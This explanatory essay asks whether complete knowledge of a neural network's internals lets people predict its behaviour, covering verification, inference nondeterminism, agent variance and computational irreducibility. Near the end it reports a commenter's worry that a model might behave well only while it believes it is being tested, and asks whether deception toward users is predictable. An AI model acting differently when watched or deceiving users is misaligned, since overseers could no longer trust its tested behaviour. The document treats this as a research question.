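# Whether complete knowledge of a neural network's internal state lets us predict its behaviour

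## Weights, activations and four kinds of prediction

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that work on text. Developers choose a general layout, fill it with random numbers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. They do not write the rules for choosing words themselves. The final numbers are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can read all of them, and can also record every intermediate number the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

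Researchers cannot predict from this information alone how the network will respond to a new prompt (the text a user types in). Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain plus an electrode on every neuron, and suggests that predicting new responses from it would still be very hard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the same situation from the perspective of philosophy of science in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers know the network's numbers exactly and can compute its output for any input, but it is not obvious how to use this to predict or control the network as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on that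 year's International AI Safety Report, insufficient research into how models function is one reason why managing their risks remains difficult.

"Predict" covers several different tasks, and complete knowledge of a network's weights and activations may be enough for one and not for another. In one sense, a person who can compute the network's output for any input can already predict everything it will do. The complaint is odd if "predict" is meant in that sense, but it is fair for some of the other tasks.

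### What the numbers are

A network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

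The weights (here the term includes the constants) are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Large language models have billions or trillions of them. According to Quanta Magazine, the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, then a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this process repeats trillions of times. Activations are the numbers that the units compute while the network processes a particular input, so they change with every input. A forward pass is one complete computation from input to output.

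A language model needs many forward passes to write an answer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each pass produces a probability for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A selection rule then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The next pass starts from the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes. To avoid repeating work, the program stores some intermediate results, called "keys and values", for the tokens it has already processed, and uses them when processing later tokens (Machine Learning Mastery, *Using a Transformer Model from Training to Inference*). The complete internal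 state of a run is all the model's weights, plus all the activations and stored values from that run.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network, a version of a standard textbook example, has two inputs (x1 and x2), two hidden units (h1 and h2) and one output (y).

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

y = h1 - 2·h2

Those three lines show all of the network's weights. The four weights into the hidden units are each 1, the second hidden unit has a constant of -1, and the weights into the output are 1 and -2. Here are five forward passes.

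| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network computes exclusive-or on inputs of 0 and 1, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The unit h1 counts the inputs that are 1. The unit h2 stays at 0 unless both inputs are 1, in which case the output subtracts 2 from the count, leaving 0.

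The description fails in the last row. At (2, 0) exactly one input is on, so y should be 1 by the natural extension of the rule, but it is 0. This happens because the weights make both hidden units depend only on the sum x1 + x2, so (2, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations and must produce identical outputs. Someone who had seen only the first four outputs could not have known this.

### Records of past runs and knowledge of new ones

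A complete record of the network's internal state for the row (1, 1) contains h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0. The output is already in the record, so there is nothing left to predict. If y were hidden, a researcher would only need to double h2 and subtract the result from h1.

An input that nobody has run, such as (0.3, 0.4), has no activations yet. Anyone who computes them also gets the output, y = 0.7, in the process. Complete internal knowledge for a new input therefore consists of only the weights and the input itself, which is much less than for an input that has already been run. I suspect that much of the intuition that full access must give full foresight comes from picturing an input that has already been run while talking about a new one.

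In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) draws a similar distinction for computer systems in general. "Run transparency" is knowledge of a program as it actually ran in one instance, including its hardware and data. "Functional transparency" is knowledge of the rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Having one does not guarantee having the other. For example, a log of the first four runs in the table fits exclusive-or, but it also fits many other rules.

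This distinction is slightly less sharp for language models, because they take many passes to produce an answer. Halfway through, only the activations for the tokens so far exist. A researcher can read these and try to predict the rest, and how well this works is an empirical question.

### Replay, shortcut, guarantee, estimate

**Replay** means finding an output by carrying out the network's own computation again. For (0.3, 0.4) that takes seven operations: two additions of the inputs (one for each hidden unit), a subtraction of 1, two ReLUs, a doubling and a final subtraction. Replay works on any input and requires no understanding of the network. For many purposes it is just running the network, but if a copy runs first in a sealed test environment, its output is a forecast of what the original will do, provided that the two agree. Their agreement needs checking, because random token sampling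 and the hardware that large models run on may make their outputs differ.

A **shortcut** computes the output, exactly or approximately, with less work than running the network. The tiny network has one. If s = x1 + x2, then y is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 - s when s is above 1. This formula takes at most four operations (one addition, two comparisons and one subtraction), while running the network takes seven.

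The shortcut came from noticing that both hidden units do the same sum, but a network with billions of weights may not contain that kind of redundancy. Dean Ball raises this worry in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* by quoting the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who argues that a person can have all the information needed to work out what a system will do and still face an irreducible amount of computation. Having every weight does not settle how far this applies to trained networks, because that depends on how much computation prediction requires.

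A **guarantee** is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes verification, which covers all admissible inputs, from a test, which checks one. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ, verification means proving that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. Researchers most often study local robustness, which for an image classifier means that every image within a small distance of a given image receives the same label.

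We can prove that the tiny network's output y never exceeds 1 for any real inputs. If s is at most 1, then h2 is zero and y equals h1, which is at most 1. If s is greater than 1, then y is 2 - s, which is less than 1. No number of test runs could establish this, since there are infinitely many inputs, though four replays are enough to prove it for the four pairs of 0 and 1. Verifiers usually work by searching for a counterexample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a task in which the user specifies the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs, and the answer is "no" if any allowed input leads to an unsafe output. In the tiny network, the point (2, 0) is a counterexample to the claim that y is 1 whenever exactly one input is nonzero.

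A guarantee about a network's output may not determine the output for a particular input. Knowing that y never exceeds 1, for example, does not tell us what y is at (0.3, 0.4). For large networks, we still need to find out how fast the work of proving a guarantee grows with the size of the network, and whether anyone can state the properties people care about, such as honesty, in a form that can be proved.

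An **estimate** is an approximate figure for the average output, or for how often some behaviour occurs, over a stated distribution of inputs. The usual method is to run the network on a random sample of inputs and average the results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) attempts to estimate the average from a particular network's weights, without running any samples through it.

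For the tiny network, this takes only a little calculus. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, the average of y is 2/3, and y exceeds 0.9 in 19% of cases. Sampling would need roughly 560 runs to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.01. The average depends heavily on the input distribution. It is 1/2 when the four pairs of 0 and 1 are equally likely, and -1/12 when the inputs are uniform between 0 and 2. Such estimates also give little information about any single input. They would be useful for behaviour so rare that a sample of practical size would probably miss it, if they can be calculated from a trained network's weights.

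### Prediction without a compact description

People who complain that they cannot predict a network often want a compact description of it, which is an account much shorter than its weights from which a person could work out its behaviour. For the tiny network, "it computes exclusive-or" is a compact description that is valid when the inputs are 0 or 1, and the three-part formula in s is one that is valid for all inputs.

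Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that the weights and elementary operations completely describe a trained network, but say that nobody they know feels they understand how it works. They think this description lacks compactness. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Shortness alone is not enough, though, since a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out.

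None of the four kinds of prediction needs a compact description. A computer can replay a network whose weights no person has looked at, and a verifier can produce a valid proof with too many cases for anyone to read. A compact description also doesn't always make prediction fast. "It plays the best possible move" is a short description of a perfect Go program, but working out the move from that description would take far longer than running the program.

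More than one description can also fit. When each input is 0 or 1, the rules "exactly one input is on" and "the sum is odd" both match the tiny network's output. At (2, 0), the first rule gives 1, while the odd-sum rule and the network both give 0. At (3, 0), both rules give 1 and the network gives -1.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. It was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit, meaning every subset of its components that might be responsible for the behaviour. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 different ways. As they increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median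 number of such readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say that large language models may differ. They also note that someone who only wants correct predictions might not mind having several explanations. That seems right for inputs on which the explanations agree, but on new inputs they can give different predictions, as with the two rules above. Larger networks are also harder to describe, partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks trained on complex tasks may have no compact description.

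## Whether the same weights and input always give the same output

Chatbots often answer the same question in different words, even though a run should be easy to predict from an earlier one with the same weights and input, since both should do the same arithmetic. Most of this variation is deliberate. The rest comes from how computers round numbers.

### Deliberate randomness

A forward pass gives each possible next token a score. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A program called the sampler then picks a token. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude's sampler draws at random from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999.

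The amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature. The sampler divides the scores by this number before applying the formula, so high temperatures make the probabilities more equal. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the token with the highest score.

Even at higher temperatures the draw is repeatable, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed. In the earlier four-word example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, "the" covers the stretch from 0.44 to 0.77, so a draw of 0.60 selects it. The same seed gives 0.60 again, which selects "the" again. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers, accepts a seed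 with each request for this purpose. Sampling therefore doesn't prevent someone who knows the seed and the sampler's rules from reproducing the output.

### Differences that remain at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, where no token is drawn at random, a language model can still give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

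The explanation starts with rounding. Many language models compute in a format called bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits and uses only seven of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. Between 1 and 2, the format has 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds any other number in that range to the nearest available value. Between 8 and 16 it also has 128 values, so the spacing is 0.0625.

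Rounding makes the order of additions matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer here, though other sums can still differ. Graphics processors, which run most large models, usually keep running totals in 32 bits and round to bfloat16 when they store the result. The discrepancies in the totals are then much smaller than in this example, but a tiny one can still make the stored number round to the next value.

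Why would the order change from run to run? A popular answer is that a GPU has many cores working at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit. The usual cause, on their account, is server load:

1. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests are waiting.
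2. The software chooses its method of calculation to suit the batch size. With few requests, some cores would stand idle, so it may split a long sum into pieces, give each piece to a different core and add up the subtotals. With many requests, each core can do whole sums.
3. The two methods add the same numbers in different groupings, and rounding makes the results differ slightly.

Users cannot see the load, so the differences look random to them. No information passes between users, though. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the number of other requests in a batch often affected the result, but their wording never did.

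Some routines are exceptions and give different results for identical calculations. Cankaya found this in certain routines for models with compressed weights, where cores add their results in the order they finish. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a rerun that matched the first run bit for bit at only 30% of positions, because of one vendor-supplied routine for attention (the step in which a model combines information from different tokens). With that routine switched off, every position matched. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, traced varying outputs to the same routine on a server handling one request at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's statement that every routine in a forward pass is deterministic was therefore slightly too strong, but in all these cases using a different routine removed the problem.

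### From a rounding difference to a different text

Most rounding differences don't change which token is chosen, because one token usually scores well above the rest. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose token A's exact score is 10.00 and token B's is 9.99. The nearest bfloat16 values to 9.99 are 9.9375 and 10, so B's score rounds to 10. The scores are now equal, and an arbitrary rule decides between them, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary list. If a different order of additions lowers A's score by one step, to 9.9375, B has the higher score and is chosen.

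Qi and colleagues found a flip of this kind at the 280th token of an answer. One score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step bfloat16 allows at that size, and two tokens swapped ranks. Exact ties are also common where answers diverge. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's answers in two 16-bit formats. In 30 of the 59 cases where the answers diverged, the top two scores were exactly equal in bfloat16.

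The chance that switching to a different type of GPU changes a model's top-scoring token depends on the gap between the top two scores and how much that gap shifts. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. In about 1% of positions, the gap was under 0.1, which means that the top token was at most about 10% likelier than the runner-up. The typical shift in bfloat16 was 0.063. Very roughly, then, the gap is smaller than the shift in 0.6% of positions, and the top token changes in half of those, because the other half of the shifts widen the gap. At 0.3% per token, a 300-token answer has about a 60% chance of at least one change. A fuller version of this calculation by Cooper and colleagues typically overestimated the measured rate of divergence by a factor of about 1.5, which is close for rates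 that ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

The same measurements suggest that extra precision makes flips rarer but cannot eliminate them. Near zero, the number of gaps below a given size is proportional to that size, so cutting the rounding noise to a tenth also cuts the number of flips to a tenth.

After a single flip, the two runs are processing different text, so they would differ from then on even with perfect arithmetic.

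Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test results by running models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between settings in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On a harder set, the standard deviation across settings was 9 percentage points for the model's accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers to a given problem. The harder set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers, but many papers report smaller improvements.

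Rounding also disturbs runs that use random sampling. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that changing the other requests in a batch noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but affects those near 0 or 1 much less. If the probability of "all" moves from 0.440 in one run to 0.442 in the next, the same seed can produce a draw of 0.441 in both, which gives "the" in the first and "all" in the second. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that a fixed seed fails in the same way for models that generate images.

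### The cost of fixing the order

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines whose order of additions depended on batch size with ones that always add in the same order. All 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, since the weights, prompt and temperature had not changed.

The fixed-order routines were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the routines, and 42 seconds with an improved one. The slowdown has since shrunk. LMSYS measured an average of 34% later in September 2025. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose fast routines for the expected workload in advance and kept to them, which brought the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fixed-order routines with minimal slowdown in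 a large production model. The remaining reason to tolerate the variation is that it is often harmless. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, a change in load altered the ordinary software's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

A "deterministic" setting may not cover every case. A server can also process a long prompt whole or in chunks, and can reuse stored keys and values or recompute them. Each choice may change the order of additions. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs in four configurations. Three of the four passed every comparison on a Llama model, but all four failed some on a Gemma model. Qin and colleagues then built a server that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. They also gave a machine-checked proof that, under some assumptions about the compiler and hardware, scheduling and reuse of stored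 values cannot change the server's scores.

None of this makes different types of GPU give the same output, because their circuits add numbers in different ways. With ordinary bfloat16 software, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, did not produce the same text on all three NVIDIA GPU types that Cooper and colleagues compared in September 2026. To fix this, they rewrote the large weighted sums that make up most of the computation, using only basic operations that every GPU must round in the same way, in an order that depends only on the size of the calculation. The results of these sums were then identical to the last bit on all three types. All the texts were also identical in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the texts for one problem diverged at one token, which they traced to the attention routine, which they had not rewritten.

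### What exact replay requires

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a mathematical function of everything that can affect it. In a slightly simplified form:

output = F(prompt, seed; weights, deployment; batch)

Here "deployment" means the hardware and software, and "batch" means whatever else the server is doing at the time. Fixed-order routines give the same result for every batch, so someone replaying a run needs to know the batch only if those routines weren't used.

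The weights must also be in the number format that the original run used. When Du and colleagues ran the same models in bfloat16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, repeated runs within each format were identical, but 49% to 100% of answers differed between formats. The prompt must include any text that the software adds without showing the user. For example, one Llama model's standard template inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when tests ran past midnight, the changed date caused what looked like disagreement between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems.

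The sampler's rules matter as well as its seed. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and in December 2024 its engineers found that the sampler on one of them occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Two parts of the program were running at different precisions, which led to different results for which token was most likely.

The remaining factor is the order of operations, which one can record instead of fixing. Cankaya lists what to record: the GPU model, how the work is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass. This is enough to reproduce the original run exactly, provided no routine adds numbers in whatever order they finish being computed. Reproducing the run does not require the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs, and in a test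 on one attention block of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers.

The same weights and input do not always give the same output. They specify a calculation in exact arithmetic, but a real machine carries out one of many possible rounded versions of it. If the rounded version and the random seed are also known, the output can be reproduced exactly.

### Agents and their surroundings

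An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Small numerical differences can have larger consequences in an agent. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered the command itself in 2 of 188 test requests.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents trying to repair faults in real software. When the whole test was repeated ten times with the same agent, the best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation. In one task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole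 directory and succeeded. Neither had used a tool before the split, so the environment could not have caused it, but the runs then diverged further because their different commands returned different information.

Bjarnason and colleagues write a run as a sequence C, G1, R1, G2, R2 and so on, where C is the opening prompt, each G is text from the model and each R is a response from outside. The weights, seed and order of operations together determine each G from everything before it, but they do not determine any R. If the responses come only from files and programs, a researcher can copy those too and replay the whole run. If they come partly from a live web page or a person, the next R may depend on what the page contains at that moment or what the person decides to write.

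This is not a problem for a past run, because a log of the responses is enough. For a future run, complete knowledge of the network only lets us predict how the model will answer if the user replies in a particular way. If a user could send just ten different replies at each of five turns, there would be 100,000 conversations to run, and real users can choose from far more than ten replies.

Developers therefore often test agents against a simulated user. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran a full set of tasks three times, each time with a fresh simulated user and environment, and found that GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points. An average can evidently be steady even when single runs vary, but real users may write different things from simulated ones.

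## Whether prediction can be cheaper than running the network

A replay takes at least as much work as the run it predicts. A method that took less work would be more useful, but many writers doubt that one exists for large networks. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), a neural network is so complex that the only way to predict its behaviour on a set of inputs is, in effect, to run it on them. Writers usually support this view with Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility.

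### Computational irreducibility

In traditional physics, a shortcut is often a formula. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram gives the example of an idealised planet orbiting a star. We can use a formula to calculate the planet's position on a future date without tracing the motion in between. A system is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. Wolfram writes that there is no way to predict such a system "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself. He does not say how many steps count as "almost as many", so it is unclear whether a prediction that took half as many steps would refute a claim of irreducibility.

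Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. A simple kind is a row of black and white cells, with a rule that sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the three nearest cells above it. There are 256 such rules. Some produce patterns that soon repeat and are easy to predict. Others, such as rule 110, produce complicated patterns that seem impossible to predict without working out every row.

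Complicated patterns can still have shortcuts. Under rule 90, each cell is the exclusive-or of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours, so it is black when exactly one of them is black. From a random starting row, the result looks random. But algebra shows that after 1,024 steps, each cell is the exclusive-or of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the starting row. Finding one cell this way takes one operation, while working row by row takes about half a million. Wolfram knows of reducible systems that look complex, but strongly suspects that they are very rare.

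Wolfram gives two reasons for thinking that irreducibility is common. First, a universal system can carry out any computation, given the right starting state, so it can imitate any machine built to predict it. A machine that could always predict the universal system faster than the system runs would therefore have to predict itself faster than it runs. Second, his Principle of Computational Equivalence is that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. A predictor would then be no more sophisticated than the system it predicts. Wolfram presents the principle as a law of nature, but accepts that some aspect of it could turn out to be wrong.

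### The argument applied to neural networks

The case for the unpredictability of neural networks goes roughly as follows:

1. Systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform computations as sophisticated as any predictor's.
2. No predictor can reliably outrun such a system.
3. Trained neural networks are systems of this kind.
4. Therefore nobody can foresee what a network will do without running it, even with complete knowledge of its weights.

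The step from equal sophistication to equal speed is weak. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, compares three programs that count bacteria which double in number every generation. For 20 generations, a program that adds each new bacterium separately needs 1,048,575 additions. One that doubles the total each time needs 20 doublings, and one that calculates 2 to the power of 20 by repeated squaring needs five multiplications. All three compute the same thing, and any general-purpose computer can run them. Wolfram's argument about universal systems shows that no predictor can be faster in every case, but one could still be much faster in most of the cases that interest us.

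The most direct evidence on whether trained networks are irreducible comes from experiments in Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). Wolfram replaced ordinary networks with grids of cells that each follow one of two simple rules. He trained them by changing one cell's rule at random and keeping the change if the results got no worse. After 50,000 changes, one grid came close to computing a chosen function, but its internal patterns showed no recognisable mechanism. He concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that we can expect these to be irreducible. On this view, a network that people can understand cannot use the full power of computation.

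Dean Ball reaches a similar conclusion in Hyperdimensional by comparing networks to markets and biological evolution, which produce order without a designer. Ball calls such systems irreducible, but expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though never perfectly so. Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) relies on a comparison with ecosystems and brains. Park argues that even with access to a complex agent's internal data, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it.

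Wolfram's experiments don't rule out a shortcut. The function he chose jumps between 0 and 1, so someone who knows it can predict the grid's output on the training examples without looking at any cells. In another experiment, the task was to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, placing one cell with the second rule in the right position, but training usually found something more complicated. This is good evidence that trained systems often lack a simple mechanism, but it may be possible to predict their behaviour without one.

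*P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (Wolfram, 2026), a study of very small Turing machines, gives clearer examples. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one position at a time. One machine in the study returns every input unchanged, but takes 509 steps to do so for the input 127. Anyone who has noticed that its output always equals its input can predict the output immediately.

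Wolfram also searched all 2,985,984 machines of a slightly larger size. One of them has a worst-case running time that roughly doubles with each extra binary digit of input, and the only other machine of that size that computes the same function is an equivalent twin. The computation is therefore irreducible within this class. But the difference between the output and the input repeats in a cycle of 16, so a predictor outside the class could store 16 numbers and do one addition. Whether a computation has a shortcut can therefore depend on which predictors we allow.

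Such searches are infeasible for networks with billions of weights, and it is very hard to prove for large computations in general that no faster method exists. The claim that a particular large language model is irreducible is therefore a conjecture. It is plausible for exact outputs, since there is no obvious reason why training would leave much removable computation. It is less plausible for approximate outputs. Wolfram found that his small networks still worked after he rounded their weights to a limited set of values, and engineers routinely do the same to large models so that they need fewer computing resources. The rounded model can then predict the original's behaviour imperfectly, using fewer resources than the original.

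Havlík (2025) makes a different argument for unpredictability, based on chaos. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, he compares neural networks to the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected the trained network as much as choosing all new starting weights. This sensitivity makes it hard to predict which network a training run will produce, but the question here is about a finished network whose weights we already have.

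### Exact prediction and useful prediction

Even if large networks are irreducible, that may not matter much for practical prediction. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram never precisely defines a "step", and tries several ways of making the idea exact.

On one reading, a system is irreducible if no single method can determine, for every possible starting state, whether it will ever stop. This is undecidability, and there could still be many methods that each work on a large group of cases. On another reading, a system is irreducible if the time any other method needs grows at least as fast, as runs get longer, as the time needed to run the system. Another method could still be faster for every run of practical length. On a third reading, finding the exact answer is an NP-hard problem, one for which nobody knows a method that stays manageable as the inputs grow. Finding the shortest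 route through 100 towns is an example, but there are fast methods for finding a fairly short route.

Tabatabaei Ghomi also describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), who merged neighbouring cells of a cellular automaton into larger blocks. This discarded some detail, but patterns from supposedly irreducible rules then followed much simpler rules that do have shortcuts. He concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if we require predictions to cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise, which scientists do not require of weather forecasts or even of astronomy.

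This matters for the philosophical theory of weak emergence. Mark Bedau counts a large-scale feature of a system as weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the small-scale rules. A pendulum's position is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives it for any time, but the position of a ball in a pinball machine seems to be. Bedau uses irreducibility to explain why nobody will ever find a formula for the ball. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that this explanation works only if "derive" means "derive perfectly", and that by this standard every physical system is weakly emergent, including the pendulum. If an imperfect derivation is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only way.

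Nobody can predict a real pendulum perfectly, but we can replay a neural network exactly if we know the order of operations and the random seed. It is therefore reasonable to ask for perfect prediction of a network, though irreducibility may well mean that this always takes about as much computation as running it. However, most people who want to foresee a network's behaviour don't need to predict every token.

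Several readers made this objection in the comments under *The limited upside of interpretability*. One argued that we can predict that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, will beat a human player, even though we cannot say which moves it will make without running it. Another pointed out that people are also complicated, yet we can make many useful predictions about someone if we know their goals and habits. A third complained that irreducibility treats how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no property, when it is a matter of degree.

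Park largely agreed that coarse predictions are possible. The remaining disagreement was about whether researchers can get them from a network's internals, and whether they would hold in situations unlike those already tested. Park thought running the system in a secure copy of its environment would give more information for the effort. One commenter replied that this fails for deception, since researchers would have to fool a model that behaves well only while it believes it is being tested.

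Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", which are aspects that can be predicted with less work than running the system. He doubts that the pockets in neural networks will match what people care about, and the main question seems to be whether they do. Whether a model will try to deceive its user might be predictable with less work, like AlphaZero's chance of winning, or it might not, like AlphaZero's 30th move. No general theorem settles this, so researchers have to find out for each property.

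### One forward pass and a long answer

Wolfram's examples can run for any number of steps, but a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. For each token, a standard network does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, plus some work to combine information between tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 140 billion operations per token, which modern hardware can do in a fraction of a second.

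Even if a forward pass had no shortcut, we could still predict the next token for a particular prompt by running a copy of the network. The lack of a shortcut matters when there are too many possible prompts to run, or when the run is very long.

Runs can become long because a language model reads its own output. Each token can store information for later passes, so the total computation has no fixed limit. Several theorems show how powerful such repetition can be. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) proves that recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every step, can simulate any Turing machine, and that 886 units are enough to simulate a universal one.

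The construction stores a stack of binary symbols in a single activation. Each symbol becomes a digit in base 4, with 1 standing for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To read the top symbol, the network multiplies this number by 4, subtracts 2 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Here that gives 1.25, which is limited to 1. To remove the symbol, the network multiplies the stored number by 4 and subtracts the top digit, 3, leaving 0.25, which represents a stack containing only 0.

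This works for stacks of any size only if the activation can have unlimited digits. A bfloat16 number can hold about four symbols.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, don't feed their activations back in this way, but they can use the tokens they write as memory. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) proved in *Attention is Turing-Complete* that an idealised transformer, again with unlimited precision, can simulate any Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens, with a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text. Without these intermediate tokens, the same kind of transformer can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel stages, which most theorists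 believe excludes many step-by-step calculations.

These results do give a rigorous form of irreducibility. A classic theorem shows that a Turing machine can solve some problems within n³ steps, where n is the input length, that no Turing machine can solve within n² steps on every input. Some idealised transformer can solve such a problem by generating roughly n³ tokens, so no Turing machine can produce all of its answers within n² steps.

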